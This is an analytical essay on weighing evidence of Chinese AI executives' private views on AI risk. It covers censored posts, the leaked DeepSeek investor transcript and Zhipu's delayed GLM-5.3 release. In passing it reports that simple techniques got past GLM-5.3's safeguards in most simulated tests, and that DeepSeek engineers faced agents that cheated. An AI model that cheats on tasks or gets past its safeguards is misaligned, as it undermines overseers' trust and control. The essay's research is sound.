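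The same method works on translations. In *【404维修站】从“中国间谍”到“竞争对手剑蝶* (2026), China Digital Times, a site that documents Chinese censorship, compared a Chinese version of a New York Times commentary about Nvidia's Jensen Huang with the English original. According to the comparison, the translation was faithful overall, but it replaced some references to China with veiled wording and omitted a passage about the alleged smuggling of $7 billion of Nvidia equipment into China.

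Those changes are suspicious because they all concern the same subject. A single missing passage, as in the shortened English text of Eddie Wu's 2025 keynote, is much weaker evidence, because anyone who abridges a speech has to leave something out. If a company's transcript omitted a warning that was in the recording, the recording would be better evidence of what the speaker thinks, and the company's editors would be the people most likely to have removed the warning.

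### The archives, and how much of WeChat they reach

Analysts who don't run their own trackers depend on archives. Weiboscope, a University of Hong Kong project, sampled Weibo users with more than 1,000 followers. The Media Law Project (2016) reports that Weiboscope collected 226 million posts in 2012, of which more than 10.9 million later became inaccessible. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) dates the tracking to 2012–2018, so it doesn't cover anything the executives said about AI in 2025 or 2026.

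The same university's WeChatscope tracks WeChat's public accounts, which work like blogs. *Censored on WeChat* (Wang and Fan, 2019) describes the project's first full year, when it tracked more than 4,000 accounts and saved 1.04 million articles. About 500,000 public accounts were active every day in 2018, so the project covered less than 1 percent of them.

FreeWeChat is run by GreatFire, the anti-censorship group behind FreeWeibo, a similar archive for Weibo. It has saved over 45 million posts, and WeChat later censored more than 700,000 of them. In November 2025, GreatFire lost its American hosting company after a complaint from Tencent, WeChat's owner. It had already moved the archive to a second host and kept it online. FreeWeChat looks for posts that contain sensitive keywords, so it could miss an engineer's essay about losing control of AI that uses none of them.

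China Digital Times' archive of deleted articles was still operating in late 2026. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) reports that its editors found 39 deletions in November and had collected 2,785 articles in all. anoni.net's *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026) examines the 31 articles added that month, of which 29 came from WeChat public accounts and none from Weibo. These numbers depend on where the editors look and how much time they have, so they don't show that Weibo had stopped deleting posts.

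All of this concerns WeChat's public side. Trackers can't access private chats, closed groups or Moments, the feed that users share with their contacts, so they rely on accounts from the people involved. In October, China Digital Times (2026) covered several users' reports that they had been permanently suspended after posting "Lately, I've grown used to quiet, uneventful days".

Screenshots are often the only record of the original text of a deleted or altered post, and they are easy to forge or crop. An analyst should look for copies from people who don't know each other, or for confirmation from the speaker's company.

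### Who removed it

*Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014) cites an earlier finding that 16.25 percent of a random sample of Weibo messages had disappeared. An unknown share of these were removed as spam or deleted by the users who posted them.

An executive who deletes a post may be frightened, or may just regret a clumsy sentence. If the press office deletes it, the company thought the post was bad for business or politically risky. A moderator may also remove a post on a guess or an official order, and neither shows whether the executive meant the remark. In every case, the evidence of belief is that the executive wrote the post, since the deletion shows only that someone wanted it removed.

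WeChat puts a notice on the dead page, which is the easiest clue to check. Wang and Fan counted these in 2018:

| Notice | Articles | Who may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted by the publisher | 8,092 | The author, or someone with power over the author |
| Violates laws or regulations | 2,950 | The authorities or WeChat's own reviewers |
| Account blocked | 406 | WeChat or the authorities |
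| Reported by multiple people | 206 | Other users, then WeChat |

About 70 percent of the notices stated that the publisher had deleted the post. Wang and Fan still attribute these deletions to the censorship system, arguing that people often delete posts after a warning from an employer or senior colleague. They may be right, but a notice doesn't show whether the publisher was warned, or whether an executive or the press office deleted the post.

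In 2012, the Weibo error message "Permission denied" meant that the platform had removed a post, because users could not produce that message themselves. "Post does not exist" could mean that the user had deleted the post, but Zhu and colleagues also saw this message after censorship.

The timing of a deletion helps a little in identifying who was responsible. If a post disappears within minutes, a filter or a watchful moderator probably removed it, though authors also delete posts quickly when they spot a mistake. If it disappears after a newspaper quotes it, the deletion is harder to attribute, because by then the author, the press office and the regulator have all had a chance to read the post.

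Whether copies of a post also disappear is usually a better clue to who deleted it. Early on 27 July 2012, while users were discussing deaths in the Beijing rainstorms, 44 Weibo posts containing the phrase "37 people" vanished within five minutes. Different users had written them over several days, so they can't have been responsible for the deletions. This pattern doesn't establish whether Weibo acted on an order. An order is much more likely if copies of a remark disappear from rival platforms at the same time, and unlikely if Chinese news sites go on quoting it.

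Leaked directives are the most direct evidence of a censorship order. China Digital Times collects them and checks them against Chinese media reports to see whether editors complied. Officials sometimes give these instructions orally, so the published wording may be inexact. The date given may also be that of the leak rather than the order. Failing to find a directive is very weak evidence that none was issued, because most presumably never leak.

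Companies may also benefit when other people's posts disappear. In October 2026 China Digital Times reported a wave of censorship, including deleted opinion pieces, after faulty brake-pedal brackets were exposed in a luxury car made by Huawei and its partner JAC. An analyst can't tell from the deletions alone whether Huawei, the platforms or officials wanted the articles gone.

### Wang Xing's poem

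In May 2021 Wang Xing, chief executive of the food delivery company Meituan, posted a Tang dynasty poem on Fanfou, a small social media site. He had posted there about three times a day for 14 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *An internet entrepreneur explains why he deleted a 1,000-year-old poem*. The 28-character poem, Zhang Jie's "The Book Burning Pit", mocks China's first emperor, who burned books to suppress dissent. In the poem, a revolt starts in the east before the ashes are cold, and its eventual leaders are men who never cared for books.

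Many readers took the emperor to be Xi Jinping. Regulators were investigating Meituan and had fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion the month before, as BBC News' *Meituan* (2021) recounts. Meituan's shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent the following Monday, and the company lost $26 billion in value over two days. The Star (2021) called Meituan the biggest loser in a broader fall of technology shares, so the poem may not explain the whole drop. The fall is also poor evidence of what Wang meant, because an investor who thought the poem was innocent would still have sold if they expected regulators to take offence.

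Wang deleted the post on the Sunday and explained that he had been thinking about competition. Meituan's biggest rival appeared to be the delivery service Ele.me, he wrote, but the real threat might be a company or business model that nobody had noticed yet, as The Standard's *Fiery poem posted by CEO burns Meituan* reported. This explanation fits the poem, because the emperor in it was watching the wrong rivals. SOAS China Institute's *Wang Xing and a Taste for Tang Poetry* (2021) points out that he suppressed scholars, but the revolt came from men who weren't scholars.

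But Wang would have needed a harmless explanation whether or not it was true. He enjoyed literary classics and must have known how people usually read this one. He could have warned about overlooked competitors without mentioning a book-burning emperor, which makes the political reading slightly more likely, though he may have meant both.

Even the timing is unclear. The South China Morning Post reports that he posted the poem on the Sunday, but a CNN report carried by KTVZ, *What an ancient poem says about China’s fearful tech tycoons*, dates it to the previous Thursday. He therefore withdrew it either within hours or after about three days. The longer delay would suggest that other people's reactions changed his mind.

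Beijing officials later summoned Wang and told him to keep out of the spotlight for a while, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and reported in The Standard's *Meituans Wang Xing told to shun spotlight*. This shows that officials disliked the attention, but not that they ordered the deletion or knew what he meant. Analysts had the text, the company's confirmation of it and Wang's explanation, which is more than they will usually get, and they still couldn't determine what he meant.

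### Deleted remarks about AI danger

None of the 39 titles that China Digital Times listed for November 2026 is about the dangers of AI. The largest groups cover a man jailed after helping migrant workers claim unpaid wages, a detained environmental campaigner and an academic's suicide.

The empty list is weak evidence that nobody at a Chinese AI company lost a post about AI risk. Suppose that employees lost five alarming articles that month and that the archive catches one deleted article in a hundred. (Both numbers are invented, but the archive does describe its contents as a small fraction of what disappears.) The list would still have a 95 percent chance of including none of the five. If employees had lost no such articles, that chance would be 100 percent, so the empty list barely distinguishes the two cases.

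Editors also choose what to save, and they may be quicker to save an article about a jailed worker than an engineer's technical worries. Filters block some posts before anyone outside can copy them, and people are too afraid to write others.

If a famous executive such as Robin Li or Eddie Wu posted in plain Chinese that AI might kill everyone, somebody would probably take a screenshot, even if the post lasted only ten minutes. Wang's poem appeared on an obscure site and still became international news within days. An analyst who searched thoroughly for a screenshot of such a warning and found none could reasonably conclude that the executive had never posted one, but not that he was unworried about AI. A frightened founder or engineer would be more likely to say so in a closed WeChat group, and outsiders would learn of the remark only if another member leaked it.

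## Using leaked and reported private remarks: the DeepSeek investor meeting of May 2026

In July 2026, a transcript of a private talk by DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng spread through WeChat groups. On 20 May he had spent most of four hours telling investors about AGI, his company and its rivals. Outsiders seldom learn what the head of a Chinese AI company says in private, especially at such length. If Liang fears advanced AI and hides it in public, some of that fear might show in the talk. But software produced the transcript, several editors reworked it and DeepSeek didn't confirm it, so an analyst has to decide how far to trust the wording before drawing conclusions from it.

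### Grading private evidence

Private remarks reach analysts in five main forms, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What usually goes wrong | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone clips it or fakes the voice | Who made the file, and whether it is complete |
| Transcript | Mishearing, tidying, lines given to the wrong speaker | Whether a recording exists, and how many people or programs have edited the text |
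| Named witness | Faulty memory, or a paraphrase that hardens into a quotation | Whether the witness was in the room, and whether anyone else there agrees |
| Anonymous report | Readers can't judge the source's position or motive | How many sources the journalist had, and whether they heard the remark themselves |
| Hearsay | Nobody can trace it to a speaker | Whether it leads to a better form of evidence |

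The order isn't strict. A witness who remembers one startling sentence may be more reliable on that sentence than a transcript full of recognition errors. NATO intelligence services handle this by giving each report two grades, a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the particular claim.

The leaker's motive matters for all five, mostly because it affects what the leaker leaves out. An admirer might cut an alarming remark, while someone who wants to embarrass the executive has no reason to. The speaker's aims matter too, because an executive raising money behind closed doors is free of the censor but still trying to persuade investors.

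### The 42 pages

*这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) describes in detail the 42-page PDF that circulated. Speech-recognition software had transcribed an audio file called "deepseek 0520.m4a", about 3 hours 44 minutes long, and an AI system had tidied the transcript. The PDF gives 16 July as the date of compilation. It doesn't separate the speakers, so readers have to work out from context whether Liang, an investor or the moderator is speaking. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign sites for the audio and found none. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅, 2026) published a copy as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* and warned readers that it hadn't been able to check the text against a recording.

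The strongest confirmation came on 23 July, when the newspaper National Business Daily reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the content and the May date (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). That makes an outright forgery unlikely, but it doesn't verify any single sentence, because nobody can remember every sentence of a 34,000-character text. The unnamed investor could also have been the leaker.

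According to 姚, Bloomberg Law had reported on 22 May that DeepSeek's managers were telling potential investors they put breakthrough research ahead of short-term commercialisation, and that Liang had restated his commitment to open source and AGI at one or more investor meetings. Both themes run through the transcript, but a forger could also have read that report, so the match is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems.

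DeepSeek did not publicly comment on the reported remarks. 郑 (2026), in *AI周报|OpenAI遭遇史上首次评测失控事故；梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, asked the company to verify them for the business outlet Yicai and had no reply by 26 July. Feng (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, also found no official confirmation. 한 (2026), in *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?*, quotes an insider who called the information unreliable, although it isn't clear whether the insider meant the transcript or the later reports about DeepSeek's fundraising. A company would normally deny an embarrassing fake, so the silence is evidence that the transcript is genuine, but only mild evidence because DeepSeek hardly ever comments on anything.

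An authentic transcript can still be incomplete. This one has 34,000 characters for 224 minutes, or about 150 a minute, which is slow for spoken Mandarin. Pauses, a five-minute break and the removal of filler words probably explain much of the gap, but the text also trails off in places where the software seems to have failed to follow the speech. It could be missing a passing remark, but probably not a ten-minute discussion of catastrophic risk.

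### Why "it sounds like him" proves little

Many Chinese readers believed the PDF because it sounded like Liang. They had little to compare it with, mainly two interviews he gave to the publication Waves (暗涌) in May 2023 and July 2024. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports the first. The interview appeared in the month his hedge fund named its new AI company DeepSeek and set human-level AI as its goal.

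姚 sets passages from both interviews beside the transcript. In 2023 Liang said that he had stockpiled chips mainly out of curiosity, and that anyone looking for a commercial reason to do basic research might not find one. In 2024 he said DeepSeek wasn't rushing into applications because its goal was AGI. When told that an Anthropic co-founder thought DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards", he replied that they were recent graduates and interns. In the transcript he calls his team "a group of ordinary people". He explains low prices, open models and neglected products as forms of "restraint", and says DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of new machines pays for itself in about ten months.

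The match is what one would expect from either a genuine transcript or a good imitation. As 姚 points out, an AI system that tidies loose speech may also make it sound more like the Liang people already know. The passages that fit badly are better evidence that the transcript is genuine. In 2024 Liang described a company without hierarchy, but in the transcript he admits that some departments need a fairly strict one and says he has already started building it. Asked whether DeepSeek resembles Bell Labs, he answers that it is a company and has to survive. An admirer inventing a Liang speech would probably have left out both remarks.

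Liang seems to have told investors in private much the same things about goals and money that he had told reporters in public. This is evidence against the idea that his public persona is a performance, at least on those subjects. None of the interview passages that 姚 quotes concerns danger from AI.

### What the copies changed

Most readers never saw the PDF. Late on 22 July, the outlet elsewhere (别处发生, 2026) published 52 remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*. It had gathered them from several sources over the previous month and warned that some wording might differ from the original. The next day, 凤凰网科技 (2026) published a selection of "golden sentences" in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*. The Lowdown, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated 13 questions and answers into English. The longest set, with 118 remarks, is in Koutian Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From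 a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Wu took the remarks from a version by Tencent's technology news desk that sorts them by topic, and added notes written as if from 2030, but declined to verify that the meeting had taken place.

| Version | AI that builds its own successor | Releasing the strongest model | Buying "non-compliant" chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | A "singularity" that is really a long, gradual process | DeepSeek "may" release it | Included |
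| elsewhere, 52 remarks | "A gradual singularity" | Left out | Left out |
| 凤凰网科技, digest | As in the transcript | "Will" in the summary, "may" in the quotation | Missing from its remark on Huawei |
| The Lowdown, 13 answers | A process with no critical point | Left out | Left out |

The chips in the last column come from an answer about Huawei, in which Liang said the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can buy some non-compliant ones. The set of 52 also omits his figure for DeepSeek's computing power, equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. The moderator had asked listeners not to pass on such numbers, so the people who shared remarks may have made these cuts before any editor did. Whoever made the cuts thought the hardware passages were too sensitive to print.

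Small changes of wording also matter. "Gradual singularity" has become the best-known phrase from the meeting, but an editor seems to have coined it. In the full text, Liang says that the singularity "isn't a singularity", which plays down the idea more. 李 and 温, by contrast, quote Liang on the singularity in their section on the roadmap but leave out his qualification. Their introduction does describe AGI as a staircase rather than a sudden change.

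Editors also corrected errors in ways that hid them. Liang told a story about cutting a model's price to a quarter, after which staff cheered in the company chat. Huxiu's copy calls the model "DDCP", which is probably a recognition error. 凤凰网科技 changed this to "DCP" and explained it as decode context parallelism, a real technique, while the wording elsewhere is "one of our models". In Huxiu's copy, Liang also describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession to others. Koutian Wu suspects a transcription error there, and he is surely right, because keeping a model closed is not a concession to anyone.

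One correction to the leaked remarks may have hidden something relevant to AI risk. An investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and getting its coding agent to the level of "Office" and "MIS", also printed as "MILES". A note in The Lowdown identifies MILES as DeepSeek's own training framework, which makes little sense because the investor was asking about catching up with something. The names are much more likely to be Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. Another investor asked about "O4.7", and Liang said elsewhere that DeepSeek remains far behind a larger model that its maker hasn't released. If this reading is right, Liang told investors that matching Opus was fairly certain and that matching Mythos was "only a goal", and he discussed Mythos purely as a model to match, despite its hacking abilities.

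A second probable error affects how soon Liang seems to expect AGI. Both the Chinese text and The Lowdown's translation have him saying that "general intelligence" will be easy once AI can learn continually. But he then calls building it by hand tiring, bitter and labour-intensive work, which is how he had described robotics earlier in the talk. He probably said "embodied intelligence", meaning AI with a body.

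The English text is even further removed from what Liang said. The version that Sinocism (2026) published had gone through speech recognition, AI cleanup, editing by a Chinese outlet, translation by Anthropic's Claude and a final human edit. An analyst can use such a text to establish which subjects Liang covered and in what order, but not to support an argument that depends on one adverb.

### From agents to models that build their successors

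Liang describes progress toward AGI as a staircase on which each step uses the one below. The first step was the language model. The next, in 2025, was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in stages before answering. The step in 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks themselves. Liang expects agents to reach their limit without being able to replace an employee, because a new employee spends two months learning how a company works and a model can't do that.

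The next step is therefore continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works. Liang says nobody has found a method that works well. Once someone does, he expects AI to be able to do everything people can do, including research on its own next version. He places robots that do housework and look after the elderly last, because he expects AI to be able to design them by then.

Liang wants recursive self-improvement. He told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help DeepSeek build the one after it, and that this was the fastest route to AGI. When an investor asked whether there would be a tipping point, he said no, but that progress would be non-linear because AI speeds up AI research. He gave no date for AGI, but said China might match foreign models within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, which he said wouldn't be AGI.

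He also thinks DeepSeek is well behind. In a single answer he puts the American lead at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and finally two years, with DeepSeek using a twentieth of the computing power. The software may have garbled these inconsistent figures, but they all fit the explanation Eric Xu of Huawei later gave for Chinese calm, that the dangerous models are still elsewhere.

In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek will keep open-sourcing and that its strongest model "may" be open too, because he can't see any benefit in keeping it closed. News reports usually present the remark about the strongest model as a promise. Someone worried about misuse could easily name a benefit of keeping it closed, since a company can't recall a model that anyone may download. Liang discusses openness at length in terms of profit, morale and goodwill, and attaches no safety condition to it.

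### What he didn't mention

In the full Chinese text, the words for safety or security (安全), alignment (对齐) and loss of control (失控) appear zero times. The word for danger (危险) doesn't appear either. "Risk" (风险) appears four times:

- once for the business risk that a price has to cover;
- once when Liang says there is basically no risk of failing to reach AGI if his staff stay;
- twice for the possibility that they leave, which he calls the company's biggest risk.

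In the set of 52 remarks, "risk" refers only to losing staff. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the conversation, and suggests that Liang may be less worried about them than others are. The full text doesn't mention these dangers, so the editors of the shorter versions can't have removed any discussion of them.

The closest Liang comes to discussing AI risk is hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently. He calls it a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but doesn't treat it as a priority. He also says that an AI able to learn like a new employee could replace everybody, then moves straight on to the next step of the staircase. Chen Deli's public warnings at Wuzhen six months earlier were darker. If executives were hiding their worries in public, we would expect the private remarks to be the darker ones. But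 Liang and Chen may have different views, and Chen was speaking at a government conference, where speakers were expected to sound responsible.

There are decent reasons to take the silence seriously. Liang brought up self-improving AI himself, and when an investor later asked him about "recursive improvement", using the English term, he answered that the method was still missing. He was frank about other delicate matters, including the non-compliant chips and his inability to afford training a model as large as the biggest American ones. The investors also had little power over him. *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件* (中财网, 2026) reports that outside money in the first round went into a partnership that Liang manages, with a five-year lock-up and no votes.

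Liang also never mentions the official formulas about balancing development and security or keeping AI under human control, although either would have been an easy way to sound responsible. An executive who believed those phrases might have used one in a four-hour meeting, so their absence suggests that when Chinese executives do use them in speeches, it is often because of who is listening.

The best counterargument is that investors had come to hear about money. The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan, and the founder, who had just explained that his machines pay for themselves in ten months, had no reason to add that the product might escape human control. He did have a reason to discuss the chip shortage, because it was an argument for giving DeepSeek more money. His frankness about hardware therefore doesn't prove that he would have been equally frank about catastrophe.

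It is also possible that an investor did ask about safety. No one does so aloud in the transcript, but people had sent in questions and were typing more on the screen, and Liang chose which to read out. At one point he says he has gone through most of them. If he skipped a typed question about safety, it would not appear in the transcript.

The meeting was also not fully private. The moderator told the audience that Liang had mentioned sensitive information and asked them not to record the screen. Liang said that one figure, the 16,000 chips Huawei had allotted to DeepSeek, could probably be shared publicly, so he was keeping track of what might get out. A state-backed AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the round, according to Sinocism, and may have had someone listening.

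Liang's silence about risk is modest evidence that he didn't think his own roadmap might end in disaster. If he had, he would have had to lay it out step by step for several hours without a slip or a caveat, which is possible but takes discipline, and Liang rambles. The silence is much weaker evidence against a milder belief, such as that AI could become dangerous some day but gradually enough to leave time to deal with it. The September paper that lists him as an author shows that his engineers were by then dealing with agents that cheated, and he may have seen such cheating as an engineering problem in May as well.

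### What the leak cost

In late July DeepSeek reportedly suspended its second funding round, which was meant to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation above 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion). *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the pause to Liang's frustration that his remarks on Nvidia and on China's lag behind the United States had become public. 中财网 reports that Liang also told his team to review how the company discloses information and talks to investors.

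Nearly everything known about the pause comes from one Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, and the claims became stronger as others repeated them. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Liang was displeased, that some investors had heard of a pause by word of mouth and that the round might still go ahead. Bloomberg had not confirmed that the viral remarks were authentic. In ChinaTalk's account, Liang was "reportedly so furious" that he paused the round and delayed the stock-market listing. By September DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai, so any delay seems to have been short.

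If the report is right, Liang himself decided to pause. None of these accounts describes any punishment by the authorities. The remarks that caused the trouble were about chips and national standing, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a founder caught saying that AI might kill people. It does show that remarks from a closed meeting can spread across China within two months, and other founders will have noticed. Private remarks made after July 2026 are therefore likely to be more guarded and deserve less weight as evidence of what executives think.

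The leaker is still unidentified. ChinaTalk asks who in the audience had reasons to undermine Liang's plan. The file's compilation date is two days after the Financial Times reported talks on the second round, which fits a hostile leak but fits an investor showing off just as well. A hostile leaker would be unlikely to cut a confession of fear about AI, so the absence of one from the file slightly strengthens the case that Liang made none.

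### Unnamed sources and unofficial dialogues

Leaks on this scale are rare. More often an analyst has only a sentence in a news story, such as "people close to the company say the founder is worried". Such sourcing can be accurate. Bloomberg Law's 22 May account of what Liang told investors, for example, matches the transcript that surfaced two months later. But its sources were describing the main message of a meeting, which many people had heard and which DeepSeek had no great need to hide. Perhaps two or three people know a founder's private fears, and nobody else can correct an unnamed source's account of them.

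Repetition makes such claims look stronger than they are. Several articles about DeepSeek's funding pause are one piece of evidence if they all rely on Bloomberg. Accounts that reached the public independently, like those of Larry Page's private views, are much stronger evidence, but a Chinese founder's associates have much more to lose by talking.

Researchers who visit Chinese labs also report private remarks, usually as impressions. The notes from the spring 2026 lab tour are most useful where they quote someone and include the question that prompted the remark.

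Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese specialists are another source. They are often called Track II meetings because the participants don't speak for their governments. Many follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages frankness but makes the remarks hard to use as evidence. If an American participant writes that a senior figure at a Chinese lab is terrified of losing control of AI, readers can't attribute the remark to Liang, Yang Zhilin or anyone else. The speaker might be a chief executive, or a head of policy whose job is to attend such meetings. If the same person expresses this fear at three dialogues and a different American reports it each time, one person's view will look like a trend.

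The guests aren't a fair sample either. Organisers of a dialogue on AI safety invite people who care about AI safety, and a Chinese guest among worried foreigners has a reason to sound worried too. The Americans who repeat the remark also have a reason to do so, because evidence of shared fear helps justify the next meeting. A report that a guest called the danger overblown would deserve more weight than another expression of concern, because that guest would have been disagreeing with most of the people there.

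Before using such a report, an analyst can ask the person who made it whether they heard the remark themselves, in which language, whether the speaker's colleagues were present, and whether "worried" was the speaker's word or a summary. Reporters and participants can often answer these questions without naming anyone. If they can't say whether two accounts share a source, the analyst should count the accounts as one.

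## Checking statements against what companies do

A company's actions can reveal its leaders' beliefs when their speech can't, provided the company gives something up by taking them. An executive gives up nothing by repeating Xi Jinping's line about human control. But holding back a finished model gives rivals time to catch up, and engineers who spend a month testing it for dangerous abilities can't spend that month building the next one.

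A company's act is evidence that its leaders are worried if the company would not have done it had they seen no serious danger. It is evidence that they are calm if leaders who saw a serious danger would have acted differently. Often the company would have done the same thing either way, and then the act is not evidence of either view.

Collective industry pledges usually belong in that last group, as does contributing to a report such as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The report discusses existential risk and lists staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as contributors, but it carries a notice that it represents no institution's position.

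### Safety staff and pre-release tests

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares the conduct of nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Zhipu (Z.ai) answered the accompanying survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and that the American company xAI and the French company Mistral did not either.

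In response to the survey's question about technical safety research teams, Zhipu listed a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff. It described the center's job as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Chinese content rules make such a team necessary even if the company's leaders aren't worried about AI risk. Zhipu also reported having an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, but said it hadn't published the plan because the field is changing so fast, so outsiders can't check it. Alibaba has safety staff in both its model team and its security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. Budgets would be more informative than team names, but companies seldom disclose them.

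The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of biological or hacking risks for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. Zhipu had reported a score on a hacking benchmark for its GLM-5 model, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk. Mistral had published no such tests either.

Companies may also run safety tests without publishing them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but hasn't disclosed the evaluations. Few customers would ask for a self-replication test, so if DeepSeek ran one, someone at the company or in government presumably thought the possibility worth checking, though not necessarily Liang Wenfeng.

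### Zhipu's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced a new model, GLM-5.3, but withheld its weights, the numbers needed to run or modify the model independently. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger safeguards first. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Zhipu missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

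A company with calm leaders might still have done this. Two weeks is a cheap delay, and a model too good at hacking to release at once is excellent advertising. Zhipu launched it alongside a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects. Zhipu had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, so the surprise can't have been total. (A company can aim for a skill and get more of it than it expected.)

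The release is stronger evidence of what Zhipu's leaders believe than the delay, because it is irreversible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They were writing for Anthropic, a direct competitor. The weak safeguards are limited evidence of the leaders' beliefs, because anyone who has the weights can remove strong safeguards too.

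Leaders who expected serious harm from GLM-5.3 would probably have kept it on Zhipu's own servers. Alternatively, they may have believed that defenders would gain more from it than attackers, which would fit Tang Jie's case for openness. The safest reading is that Zhipu's leaders took misuse seriously enough to delay the release by two weeks but not to give it up. The episode has almost no bearing on whether they fear loss of control. Liang's remark that DeepSeek's strongest model may be open is similarly weak evidence of whether he does.

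### The Seoul signatories

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks from their models. Twenty companies eventually signed, including three from China: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. By late 2025 twelve had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese companies had. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve.

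None of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework it promised, but neither had five of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories, and Chinese censorship can't explain those five. Nationality may still have mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight that failed to publish would be about 5 percent. But that calculation can't show whether the Chinese companies' leaders were unworried about AI risk or the companies were waiting for their regulator to tell them what to write.

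Publishing a framework doesn't require much of a company, either. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A company whose leaders weren't worried could easily have produced a framework like these, so publishing one is weak evidence of worry.

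Zhipu still had no official framework when it answered the 2026 survey, and Mistral, another signatory, hadn't published one by then. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade MiniMax or 01.AI. The comparison with American companies has also become less useful. A California law has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so an American framework published after that date may show only that the company obeys the law.

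Foreign companies are useful for another reason, which is that some of their leaders have made their views plain. An analyst can therefore check how well conduct tracks belief where belief is less of a mystery:

| Company | What its leader has said or signed | Published framework by June 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 25 percent | Yes | D+ |
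| xAI | Elon Musk says AI "could kill us all" | Yes | F |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch often calls extreme-risk warnings "distraction tactics" | No | F |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Leaders rarely discuss extreme risk | No | F |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng doesn't discuss extreme risk in public | No | F |

A company's conduct is a poor guide to what its leaders believe about AI risk. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although Musk has warned about AI for over a decade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, some citing their competitors' actions. Leaders who fear AI evidently keep developing it when they expect their rivals to, so a Chinese company's failure to slow down is poor evidence that its leaders are unworried.

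### The framework for open-weight models

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu released *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which looks at first like the missing framework. It sorts models into three zones. Developers should release green models fully, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. It recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, and describes testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm as a necessary step.

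None of this binds Zhipu. Tse and colleagues address developers in general, and use "should" and "recommend" throughout. They set no numerical threshold and don't name anyone at Zhipu who has the power to stop a release. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but don't describe the safety evaluations that preceded the release of its weights. On this evidence, Zhipu has still not met its Seoul commitment.

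Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia. The other three, Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang, are from Zhipu and are listed without job titles. Neither Tang Jie nor Zhang Peng appears. Zhipu's management presumably approved the use of the company's name, and so didn't mind being associated with the subject. It had commercial reasons for this, since the document opens with several pages on the benefits of open models, and Zhipu gains if foreign governments think such models are manageable.

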